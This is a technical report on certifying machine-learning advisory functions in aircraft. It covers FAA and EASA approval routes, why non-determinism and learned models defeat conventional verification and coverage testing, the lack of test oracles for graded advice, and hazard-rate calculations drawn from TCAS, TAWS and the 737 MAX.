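# Verifying and Validating Non-Deterministic AI Advisory Functions in Aircraft and Other Safety-Critical Vehicles

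## Advisory functions and how aircraft systems are normally approved

An advisory function is equipment, usually software, that recommends an action to whoever controls a vehicle but cannot carry out the action itself. For example, if an airliner loses one of its two engines in cruise, the crew must land sooner than planned. An advisory function might then list four airports on a flight deck screen, ranked by distance, fuel, runway length, weather and rescue services on the ground. The captain can choose any of these or an airport not on the list, and the aircraft does not divert until the crew fly the new route.

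Regulators separate advising from acting in much the same way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, classifies automation by task, not by aircraft. In the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), the category nearest to advice is "assistive" automation, which helps the pilot with a task but cannot perform it alone. An autopilot on the same aircraft would normally count as "supervised" automation, because it flies the aircraft while the pilot watches. The FAA also distinguishes control automation from information automation, which calculates and presents information, such as a ranked list of airports.

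The advice may go to a remote operator on the ground or to another program. On a drone, for example, an automatic planner may take the ranked list as input and choose from it by its own rules. The ranking program is still advisory because it commands nothing, but no person checks the list before the aircraft turns.

The diversion list is also "soft", which in this report means that the output is graded or open to judgement, so several answers may be acceptable. No aviation standard defines the word this way. A tester can check a fuel gauge against the actual quantity in the tank, but two experienced captains could put different airports first and both have good reasons. Some soft outputs are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that fog will clear before arrival, and a single flight cannot show whether such a figure is right. A "test oracle" is whatever testers use to decide whether an output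 is correct. They have only a partial oracle for the diversion list, because an airport with too short a runway is plainly a wrong answer, but the order of the remaining airports is a matter of judgement.

### The conventional route to approval

In the United States, section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness regulations governs system safety for large aeroplanes. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out one means of compliance, a method the FAA accepts for showing that an applicant has met the rule. Applicants may propose others.

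Engineers first define what the system is for. They then carry out a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what would happen if the function were lost or went wrong. From this they identify failure conditions, which are the states of the aircraft that a fault or wrong output would cause. An advisory function can have few failure conditions even when its software is complex. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind. Its software and interfaces may be complex, but its possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. A diversion program could fail in similar ways, by showing no list or by showing a bad one without any sign that it is wrong.

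The engineers next classify each failure condition by its severity, which determines how often the condition is allowed to occur and how rigorous the development must be. The industry expresses the required rigour as a development assurance level (DAL). Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes how severity maps to these levels, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect. The probabilities below are the FAA's.

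| Severity class | Typical effect | Average probability allowed per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Order of 10⁻³ or less (applicants need not calculate it) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
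| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, a crew too busy to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, gives the same ranges for major, hazardous and catastrophic conditions under the European rules.

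The probability is an average over the life of an aircraft type, calculated by dividing the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur across all aircraft of that type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, a major failure condition would occur about 900 times, a little less than once per aircraft. At 10⁻⁷, a hazardous failure condition would occur nine times in the whole fleet. At 10⁻⁹, the expected number of catastrophic occurrences is 0.09, which fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable" as not anticipated to occur during the life of the type.

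The FAA treats these figures as guidelines, and meeting them provides some of the evidence a design needs, but not necessarily all of it. The FAA separately requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Designers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight.

### Why software has no failure rate

The targets apply to failure conditions of the system. Engineers can calculate how much hardware contributes to these conditions because they can estimate from experience how often parts such as pumps and processors wear out or break. Software does not wear out, so when a program misbehaves, the cause is a mistake in its requirements, design or code. The FAA calls such a mistake an "error" to distinguish it from a failure.

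Testers used to find errors by exhaustive testing and direct inspection, which still works for simple systems. In a complex system, they may be unable to determine all the possible states, or the number of tests needed may be impractical. The FAA therefore lets applicants rely on development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems Within United States Naval Aviation* (Costello and Adams, 2023) describes the civil process as one in which engineers assign failure probabilities to hardware items and assurance levels to software items.

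Level A therefore does not mean that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) notes in the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning that the reliability of software "is not quantified per se". The usual calculation covers the reliability of the input data and of the hardware that runs the code. For the diversion program, it would include the chance that the computer breaks down or that a weather report is corrupt, but not the chance that the program puts the wrong airport first.

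The safety analysis does not include a probability of pilot error, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. Where safety depends on the crew noticing a failure and responding, the applicant has to verify that the system gives the indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. The analysis may then assume that the crew respond correctly. This works well for an engine fire, which triggers a warning. When an advisory function makes a plausible but poor recommendation, there is no warning, so the crew have to notice the fault from their own knowledge of the situation.

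### From requirement to tested code

Four industry standards describe the work in detail, and the FAA recognises all of them. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, and refers readers to the other three on more specialised matters. SAE's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft, Systems, and Equipment* (2023) covers the hazard assessment and the analyses that follow from it. The standards body RTCA publishes the other two, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. Aerospace America describes ARP4754 as the "what to do" book and ARP4761 as the "how to do it" book.

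Under DO-178C, developers turn system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level ones, and then into code. For example, a system requirement for the diversion program might be that the list must leave out any airport whose longest runway is too short for the aircraft that day. The low-level requirements would then be to compare the runway's length with the length the aircraft needs, and to handle missing runway data by a set rule. All source code must also trace back to a low-level requirement, and each low-level requirement to something above it, according to *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

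Testers then write their cases from the requirements. For the runway rule, they would try a runway that is just long enough, one that is just too short, and an airport with no runway data. Once the tests have passed, they check which parts of the code the tests ran, which is called structural coverage analysis. If some code has not run, the team can add more requirements-based tests until all of it has, according to Mobility Engineering. The analysis can also expose code that serves no requirement, which the team must remove. The amount of testing grows with the assurance level, and Rapita Systems notes that level E software needs none.

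This method works well for a runway rule but poorly for an instruction to "put the best airport first". A model that has learned its ranking from data has no lines of code that correspond to individual requirements.

The process also depends on distinguishing verification from validation. Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation shows that the requirements, and the system built to them, are right for the intended use. For example, if the diversion program is required to put the nearest usable airport first, it might pass every test of that requirement and so pass verification. It would still fail validation if crews with one engine would sensibly fly another 15 minutes to reach a longer runway in clear weather. Much of the difficulty with soft functions is in validation, because it is hard to specify in advance what makes one acceptable answer better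 than another. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" differently, to refer to the data set on which they compare and tune models during development.

### EASA's AI levels

Assurance levels measure how much harm a function could do. For systems that contain machine learning, EASA has added a second scale that measures how much authority the system has. Its 2024 concept paper has three main levels with subdivisions, and EASA (2026), a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, lists a Level 0 beneath them. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the diversion case.

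| Level | What the system does | The diversion case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision | A program sorts old landing records overnight |
| 1A | Supports a person in acquiring or analysing information | A display brings together runway lengths and forecasts |
| 1B | Supports a person in making a decision | A program ranks the airports |
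| 2A | Acts automatically under the person's direction, with the person able to override everything | The system flies the diversion while the crew check each step |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks with the person, who can still intervene | The system replans the route while the pilot deals with the engine |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person who can override it after an alert | A drone diverts by itself while one operator oversees a fleet |
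| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | A drone diverts with nobody watching |

Advisory functions with a human recipient belong at EASA's Level 1B, which differs from Level 1A in that the system helps the person choose a course of action. The choice can be as small as accepting or amending a suggested radio frequency, and the system may show only some of the available options.

The boundary between Level 1 and Level 2A is less clear. EASA's overview states that the end user implements all actions at Level 1. However, a later note allows some automatic implementation at Level 1, and the text on Level 2A includes systems that carry out a course of action after a person has chosen it. A diversion program that also loads the chosen route and starts the turn when the captain presses a button could therefore belong to either level. EASA advises applicants who are in doubt to assume the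 higher level.

EASA's scale of AI levels is also hard to apply when a program receives the advice. Level 1 assumes that a person makes the decision, but no person does if a learned ranking feeds a conventional planner that then flies the route. However, EASA tells applicants to leave out tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning, such as this planner, when they work out the level. A ranking program without machine learning has no AI level, even if a pilot sees exactly the same list.

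A low AI level does not imply a low assurance level. The diversion program has no authority, but a bad list could still send an aircraft towards an airport where it cannot land safely. EASA therefore adjusts its guidance to both levels. In June 2026, it opened a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further AI techniques (EASA, 2026).

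### Operating conditions and frozen models

Aircraft manufacturers have always stated the conditions in which their equipment is meant to work. EASA asks for more formality when a system contains machine learning. The applicant defines an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the part that contains the learned model. For the diversion program, the ODD might give ranges for altitude, weight, fuel and wind, and the regions that the airport data covers. Some ranges depend on others, since a heavy aircraft on one engine cannot hold the altitude that a light one can. Developers use the ODD to decide which data to collect for training and testing, and the system can check its inputs against it in flight.

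EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, meaning that their parameters no longer change once they are on the aircraft. A model that kept learning in service would gradually become different from the one the testers examined.

Freezing a model also affects whether it is deterministic, a word that people in aviation use in more than one way. Strictly, a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. The Air Current, an aviation news service, points out that people sometimes use the word to mean conventional software as opposed to machine learning, although a frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic too. Costello and Adams describe non-deterministic systems as having several potential outputs for a single input, and add that nobody can predict their exact behaviour from the input conditions. Those two properties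 can occur separately. A frozen neural network may rank the four airports in the same order every time it receives the same data, yet its developers may be unable to predict that order without running it.

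## Why learned and non-deterministic components resist conventional verification

Engineers often say that machine learning does not fit the conventional approval process because it is non-deterministic. The term has at least four meanings, and only some of them apply to a frozen neural network.

### Four meanings of non-determinism

| What people mean | Where it occurs | Does the same input give the same output? |
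|---|---|---|
| Deliberate random sampling | Language models that draw each word at random from a list of likely ones; route planners that try random paths | Only if developers fix the random numbers |
| Small numerical or timing differences | Neural networks on graphics processors or on mixed hardware; programs with parallel threads | Nearly, and sometimes exactly |
| Learning that continues in service | Adaptive flight controls; a ranking model that updates itself after each flight | Only until the next update |
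| Fixed but opaque behaviour | Frozen neural networks | Yes, on the same hardware and software |

A program that samples at random might recommend one airport on one run and another on the next, even with the same fuel and weather. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, call this variation "stochastic" because engineers can describe it with probabilities. They can run the program 1,000 times and estimate how often it recommends each airport. Other variation has no known distribution. For example, some machine-learning software selects the fastest way to run its own code during training, and that selection can change the result.

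Numerical differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A neural network performs a great many such additions, and different processors and software libraries group them differently. Repeated runs on a single graphics processor typically agree, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but results can vary even on one machine if parallel operations finish in a different order each time, as *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes.

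Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, tested how switching between two software libraries for arithmetic affects a small image classifier. With the same network, chip and 1,000 test images, the outputs differed on every image, and on average only about 15 of 23 binary digits agreed, but the chosen label never changed. When they converted the network to 8-bit whole numbers, both libraries gave identical outputs, and so did four different circuit boards. Some desktop processors can break this agreement because they cap intermediate sums that grow too large.

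A ranking is more easily changed than a label when two options nearly tie. Airports with scores of 0.8312 and 0.8311 could swap places after a software update that nobody expected to affect the advice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a near-tie between two words in a language model can lead to different text from that point on.

When several threads in a program share data, differences in timing may change the order in which they read and write it from one run to the next. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, would still count such a program as deterministic if its designers have allowed for this variation and the whole calculation always finishes before its deadline.

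Learning in service causes larger changes. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that engineers can predict the performance of an adaptive system only if they know its learning history. Two aircraft could leave the factory with the same diversion model and, after a year on different routes, rank the same four airports differently.

Freezing the model prevents this, but training itself also varies. Cooper and colleagues note that the same training procedure may produce a different model each time. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites a case in which the same training run, repeated on different platforms, gave accuracies that differed by 2.9%. A team that corrects its data and retrains therefore has a new model and cannot assume the old test results still apply.

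### Whether a trained model is non-deterministic

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a trained model's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". They say a model responds consistently to similar inputs, but its logic comes from correlations in the data rather than from requirements people wrote.

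Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C breaks down for AI systems because they are non-deterministic. *AFE 87* (2020), a project the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) ran with engineers from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and other organisations, takes a position close to Zietsman's. The project team doubted claims of repeatability even for a model that no longer learns, because engineers may not fully understand its internal states. Wilkinson and colleagues defined "deterministic" but then stopped using the word because they found it too complex to be useful.

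This disagreement arises partly because the sources describe different systems. Zietsman's argument rests partly on random sampling, which a frozen ranking network does not do. He also argues that nobody can trace a network's behaviour to its requirements, but that is equally true of a network whose outputs are perfectly repeatable. AVSI's doubt about repeatability is hard to justify for a frozen network on fixed hardware and software, since the arithmetic is the same on every run whether or not anyone understands it.

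However, Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a model responds consistently to similar inputs, which is a stronger claim than repeatability. AVSI warns that learned components can react incorrectly to even slight changes in their inputs. A tester who gets repeatable results in a 20-knot crosswind still needs to find out how the model responds at 21 knots.

Developers can remove most of the variation by freezing the model, keeping the hardware and software the same, and fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random sequence. Engineers can then reproduce a failed test, and accident investigators can reproduce the advice a crew received. But a fixed seed selects only one of the answers the model could have given, and that answer may be a bad one. A frozen model can also give the same wrong answer every time it receives a particular input that nobody tested. The difficulties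 below all apply even to models whose behaviour is perfectly repeatable.

### Requirements and traceability

DO-178C requires teams to write down in advance what the software must do, but teams often turn to machine learning because they cannot do this. AVSI gives the example of recognising a pedestrian, which nobody has completely specified.

For the diversion program, a team might collect 5,000 past diversions and train a model to reproduce the captains' choices. The data then replaces a requirement for how the list is ordered. AVSI concluded that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because it may be incomplete and may not represent the inputs that will occur. If only a few of the 5,000 records come from winter nights, the team has specified almost nothing about those conditions, but the model will still produce a confident-looking list on a winter night.

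Using the data as the only specification is also circular. If captains tended to choose airports where their airline had a maintenance base, the model may learn to do the same, and it would then meet its specification perfectly. To conclude that the data is wrong, the team needs requirements that do not come from it, such as the rule about runway length.

Testers write test cases from requirements by dividing the possible inputs into classes within which the software should behave alike, such as "runway long enough" and "runway too short". Dola et al. point out that this depends on a specification of the inputs, which neural networks lack. The ODD provides part of this specification, but it does not specify where within each range the advice should change.

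Traceability also fails for neural networks. Engineers can trace a conventional runway rule to its own lines of code, but a neural network may spread the influence of runway length over thousands of weights, the numbers it learns in training. The same weights also affect how it responds to fuel and weather. AVSI notes that engineers can extract the weights and connections, but that these do not describe the intended behaviour.

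The network's source code is little help in judging its advice, because it consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add. The same code could run a network that recognises speech. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, says that engineers can trace nothing in a learned component's source code to design intent. They can still verify by conventional means that the code evaluates the network correctly, but this does not show whether the advice is good.

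### Structural coverage on a three-neuron network

Cofer quotes the official explanatory material on DO-178C, which gives one purpose of structural coverage analysis as helping to demonstrate "absence of unintended functions".

A very small network shows why this fails. Suppose it scores an airport from two inputs: *s*, the spare runway in kilometres, and *t*, the flying time the airport saves compared with the farthest option, in units of ten minutes. A negative *s* means that the runway is too short. The network has two hidden neurons and one output neuron:

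- neuron 1 = max(0, 2*s* + *t*)
- neuron 2 = max(0, *s* + 2*t*)
- score = max(0, neuron 1 + neuron 2)

The "max" means that a neuron outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. The airport with the highest score goes to the top of the list.

| Case | *s* | *t* | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1: 1 km to spare, 10 minutes saved | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
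| Test 2: runway 500 m too short, no time saved | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Untested: runway 500 m too short, 30 minutes saved | −0.5 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.5 | No |

Test 1 alone runs every line of code and activates all three neurons. A stricter tester might require each neuron to be both on and off at some point, which adding test 2 achieves. The short runway scores zero in test 2, which appears to confirm the runway rule, but in the untested case an airport with the same short runway scores 7.5, higher than the good airport in test 1. The untested case runs the same code and activates the same neurons as test 1, so no coverage measure based on either would reveal that anything was missing.

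In conventional code, a runway check usually compares the runway's length with a limit and ignores flying time. After testing one runway just above the limit and one just below it, a tester has good reason, from the structure of the code, to expect the same results at other airports. The network has no such limit, and the runway length at which it starts to favour an airport changes with the flying time saved.

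Larger networks have the same problem. *DeepXplore* (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of a set of networks and reached 100% code coverage every time. It proposed measuring "neuron coverage" instead, the share of neurons that the tests activate, and the same ten inputs never exceeded 34% on this measure. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a single test can reach 100% neuron coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The figures differ because *DeepXplore* counts a neuron only if an input activates it strongly enough.

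Neuron coverage has not solved the problem either. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring coverage close to 100%, and that networks still behaved wrongly in unusual cases after coverage was complete. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of errors on natural inputs. Coverage rose with the number of errors when testers included inputs designed to fool the network, so it may help find such inputs.

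### Untested inputs and unintended behaviour

If testers couldn't use the structure of the code, they would have to rely on the number of cases they try. Suppose the diversion program takes 20 inputs, five facts about each of four airports. Testing every combination of three values per input would take 3²⁰ tests, or about 3.5 billion, and would still leave the values in between untested. AVSI adds that an aircraft function can face infinitely many foreseeable conditions, including ice, dust, worn sensors and equipment failures.

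Learned components also change how reviewers search for unintended behaviour. In conventional software, a programmer might leave in a temporary instruction that hides one airport from the list. A reviewer can find the line, see that it serves no requirement and delete it. A learned system may have no such line because, as Cofer explains in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, unintended behaviour may instead emerge from the training data, and unfamiliar inputs can activate the network in new ways.

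AVSI suggests one partial equivalent, pruning, in which developers remove the weights that contribute least to the outputs. They can often remove more than 90% of a network with little effect on its performance, and AVSI compares this to removing dead code. But pruning doesn't check whether the remaining weights serve a requirement, so a harmful tendency that strongly affects the output, such as favoring nearby airports in the three-neuron example, would survive it.

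These difficulties also affect the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, which relies on development assurance to deal with software errors. Developers of a learned model usually know that some errors remain, because the model gets a measurable share of its test cases wrong. Redundancy also offers weaker protection. Manufacturers can run the same program on several computers in case one breaks down, but AVSI notes that this assumes the software is good enough to begin with. Three copies of the three-neuron network would all select the same unsuitable airport.

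### The industry's statements of concern

AVSI judged the existing guidance "necessary but insufficient" for machine learning. Software that runs a learned model should still meet the current standards, but the industry would also need new methods.

A larger group reached a similar conclusion a year later. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation equipment standards, set up a joint committee, which more than 500 engineers and researchers had joined by early 2021. The committee published two versions of its findings in 2021, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*. EUROCAE describes its version as an analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" to certify AI in safety-critical aircraft systems.

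*EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a talk on the committee's work, grouped the difficulties under specification, data, robustness and explanation. Explanation matters particularly for advice, because a model relies on correlations, while a pilot who asks why an airport is ranked first wants a cause. Developers, regulators and accident investigators would each need a different explanation.

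The committee then began work on a new standard, ED-324, to fill the gaps. In 2021 it planned to publish the first issue in 2022, but according to Zietsman the standard was still in development in mid-2026, with a target date of December.

### The oracle problem for advice

Even with unlimited time, a tester would lack a complete test oracle for the diversion list, partly because experienced captains disagree about the order. Suppose 100 captains consider the same engine failure, and 60 choose airport A while 40 choose airport B. A program that always recommends A matches 60% of their choices, which is the most any program could match. Yet a tester who treats each captain's choice as the correct answer would record a 40% error rate. If both airports are safe, the true rate of unacceptable advice is zero. Cooper and colleagues describe a related difficulty with credit scoring, where no true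 score exists to check a model against.

The best action also depends on what happens later. An aircraft on one engine might turn back to a nearby airport with a short runway or continue to a farther one with a long runway. Continuing is better if the weather holds and the remaining engine keeps running, but may be much worse otherwise. The better choice also depends on what the crew do if the weather changes on the way. Wilkinson and colleagues note the same issue in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and an action can affect the next situation and every later reward as well as the immediate one. A tester judging a single recommendation therefore has to make assumptions about the rest of the flight.

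The outcome of a flight does not reliably show whether the advice was good. Suppose fog has a 5% chance of closing airport A before the aircraft arrives and a 1% chance of closing airport B, and the two are otherwise equal. If the program sends 100 crews to A, about 95 of them will find it open. Those flights will look like successes, although B was the better choice every time. A crew can also follow good advice and find the airport closed. Nobody can observe what would have happened at the other airport. A simulator can play out both choices, but the comparison depends on how accurately it models the weather and the crew.

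### Functions with and without a reference answer

The oracle problem is much smaller when a network imitates an existing algorithm, because testers can generate a million flight conditions, run both programs on each and measure the differences. Developers may build such a network because the original algorithm is too slow or too large for an aircraft computer. One example is the cruise-level adviser from Collins Aerospace, which suggests altitudes to pilots.

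Engineers who test a neural network against the algorithm it copies still have to decide which differences matter. If the original recommends 36,000 feet and the network recommends 35,000, the extra fuel may be significant on only some flights, so it makes more sense to compare fuel burned than altitude. The tests show only that the network matches the original in the conditions sampled. If the original gives poor advice in strong headwinds, a perfect copy will too.

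A diversion model that learns from captains' choices has no reference program that testers can run to get the expected answers. They have only the recorded cases, so someone must judge each new test case. If three captains spend 20 minutes each on a case, 1,000 cases take 1,000 hours of their time. The captains will disagree on some cases, and the testers will have to decide whether to accept any airport that one of them chose or only those that all three would have been willing to use.

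## Working out how much harm bad advice can do

The acceptable error rate for an advisory function depends on the consequences of its errors. Engineers work out those consequences in the functional hazard assessment, usually before anyone has trained a model.

Much of the evidence comes from two advisory systems that airliners already carry. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system, now TCAS II, tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when one becomes a threat. The FAA calls this instruction a resolution advisory. A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) alerts a crew in danger of flying into the ground. Both use conventional software, but their failures affect crews in much the same way as the failures of an adviser built with machine learning would.

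### How advice fails

Analysts often look for failures by applying guidewords, or short prompts, to each function in turn. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) gives one set for software: omission, commission (an output when none is needed), early, late and wrong value. The paper adds that AI may need more guidewords. Advisory functions certainly need more, because the effect of advice also depends on how the recipient interprets it.

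| Failure | Example from the diversion program | What the crew are likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| None given | An engine fails and no list appears | Plan the diversion themselves, if they notice |
| Given late | The list appears after the aircraft has passed the best airport | Turn back, or accept a worse airport |
| Wrong, and obviously so | The top airport is on another continent | Ignore the list |
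| Wrong but plausible | The top airport is close and familiar, but its runway is too short for the aircraft that day | Fly towards it |
| Right but misunderstood | Two airports have similar names, and the crew select the wrong one | Fly to an airport that the program did not recommend |
| Inconsistent | Two airports swap places every few seconds | Hesitate, or stop trusting the list |

Several of these have happened with TCAS. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer jet collided over Brazil, killing everyone on the Boeing. According to *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation (Maggard, 2023), the Embraer's pilots had not realised that their TCAS and transponder were not operating, so neither crew received an advisory. Crews have also misunderstood advisories. *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) describes frequent cases in which they unintentionally manoeuvred in the wrong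 direction.

The same study found that TCAS sometimes failed to reverse an advisory when the situation required it. An adviser that rarely changes its output avoids confusing the crew, but it may keep recommending something that is no longer safe. Engineers therefore have to specify how much the situation must change before the system changes its advice.

Advice can also be inconsistent at a single moment. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rockwell Collins, Inc. Flight Display System Application* (2019) restricted the use of TCAS on aircraft with a particular display system because the display and the spoken alerts could conflict during a resolution advisory.

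### Why plausible errors usually set the severity class

The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its circular on system design and analysis, allows analysts to treat a failure as less severe if the crew can recognise it and respond in time. Obviously wrong advice therefore does little harm, because the crew ignore it and are no worse off than if the function had visibly broken down. Crews may not notice a plausible error, so the analyst has to consider what happens if they follow the advice and, for example, arrive at a runway that is too short.

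The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017) classifies misleading information and false warnings from Class A and B equipment as major failure conditions. It also classifies a loss of function as major if the crew are not told about it, but as minor if they are.

Missing advice can be just as serious as wrong advice if the crew take silence to mean that all is well. According to Maggard, the FAA classes both incorrect and missing TCAS resolution advisories as hazardous, and false ones as major. A pilot who hears nothing from TCAS has no reason to suspect that another aircraft is close. A missing diversion list is less dangerous, because a crew who have just lost an engine expect to see one.

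### From wrong advice to a rate of harm

Once engineers know the severity class, they can estimate how often bad advice would cause that much harm:

hazard rate = advisories per hour × P(wrong) × P(followed, given wrong) × P(harm, given followed)

P stands for probability. Suppose a program suggests a new cruising altitude once an hour, and 1 suggestion in 100 is wrong because it leads into severe icing. Crews follow 30% of the wrong suggestions, and 1 in 100 of those significantly reduces the aircraft's safety margins, which is a major failure condition. These figures are only illustrative, but they give

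1 × 10⁻² × 0.3 × 10⁻² = 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The target for a major failure condition is on the order of 10⁻⁵. The FAA may accept up to twice that, but this function is at three times the target.

The table shows how far each factor would have to fall if the other three stayed the same.

| Factor | In the example | To reach 10⁻⁵ (major) | To reach 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 1 per hour | 1 every 3 hours | 1 every 300 hours |
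| P(wrong) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 30,000 |
| P(followed, given wrong) | 30% | 10% | 0.1% |
| P(harm, given followed) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 30,000 |

Reducing the number of advisories helps only if it removes wrong ones. If developers suppress routine suggestions and keep the difficult ones, crews may see about as many errors per hour as before.

It is also hard to take credit for crews rejecting bad advice. Trials with pilots can measure how often crews reject it, but safety analyses leave out probabilities of crew error, and an applicant would struggle to show that crews can recognise a plausible error. The cautious alternative is to assume that crews follow all bad advice. The hazard rate then rises to 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the program must not be wrong more than once in 1,000 suggestions.

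When applicants estimate the probability of harm, the FAA also usually expects them to assume that the aircraft will meet the conditions it is designed for, including flight on instruments, unless they have sound statistics to justify a lower probability. For example, if a bad suggestion matters only in cloud, an applicant would usually need such statistics to claim that the aircraft is in cloud only a tenth of the time.

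Similar calculations exist for TCAS. The FAA's *AC 20-151C* (2017) limits how often TCAS may fail to issue an advisory without indicating a fault to 10⁻⁴ per hour near airports and 10⁻⁵ per hour en route. Applicants may assume that a threatening aircraft appears once every 10 hours near airports and once every 200 hours en route. These figures allow TCAS to miss about 1 threat in 1,000 near airports and 1 in 500 en route. *Report on RA Downlink Contingency Tree Study* (2007) describes a computer tool that combines event probabilities to estimate whether sending TCAS advisories to air traffic controllers would reduce collisions.

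### When the adviser and the pilot err together

The multiplication is exact only if engineers measure each factor under the right conditions. For example, they need to know how often crews act on the errors that the program actually makes. If they insert random errors into routine simulator flights, they may get a very different figure, because a program is more likely to be wrong in unusual situations, when the crew are also busier and mistakes may be more dangerous.

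Suppose 10% of the altitude suggestions come in hard situations and 90% in routine ones. The figures below are again illustrative.

| Situation | Wrong | Followed if wrong | Harm if followed | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (90% of suggestions) | 0.2% | 25% | 0.5% | 0.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hard (10% of suggestions) | 8.2% | 75% | 5.5% | 34 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Calculated from overall averages | 1% | 30% | 1% | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

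The averages are the same as in the first example, so multiplying them again gives 3 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the routine and hard rates gives the true figure of about 34 × 10⁻⁵, 11 times higher. Almost all of the hazard comes from the hard situations. To meet the target by improving accuracy only in hard situations, developers would have to cut the error rate there from 8.2% to about 0.19%, slightly below the rate in routine situations.

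The FAA tells analysts to account for such dependencies. If they cannot show that failures are independent of one another, the FAA treats those failures as a single failure, so its ban on catastrophic single failures applies. For instance, if a program and a crew rely on the same faulty weather report, the crew's check provides little independent protection.

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019 show how one fault can affect both the machine and the pilots. The system involved, MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down by itself rather than advising the pilots. Boeing classed its unintended activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond promptly. According to the US accident investigator's report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019), Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser,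 the tail surface that MCAS controlled. It did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause this movement.

On the accident flights, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, made the control column vibrate, and set off warnings about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. Boeing's test had left out these other alarms, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

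The General Aviation Manufacturers Association later reviewed the recommendations that followed these accidents. Its *Predictive Flightcrew HEA* (2024) describes a process for predicting crew errors, but manufacturers do not have to use it.

### From a safety target to a model requirement

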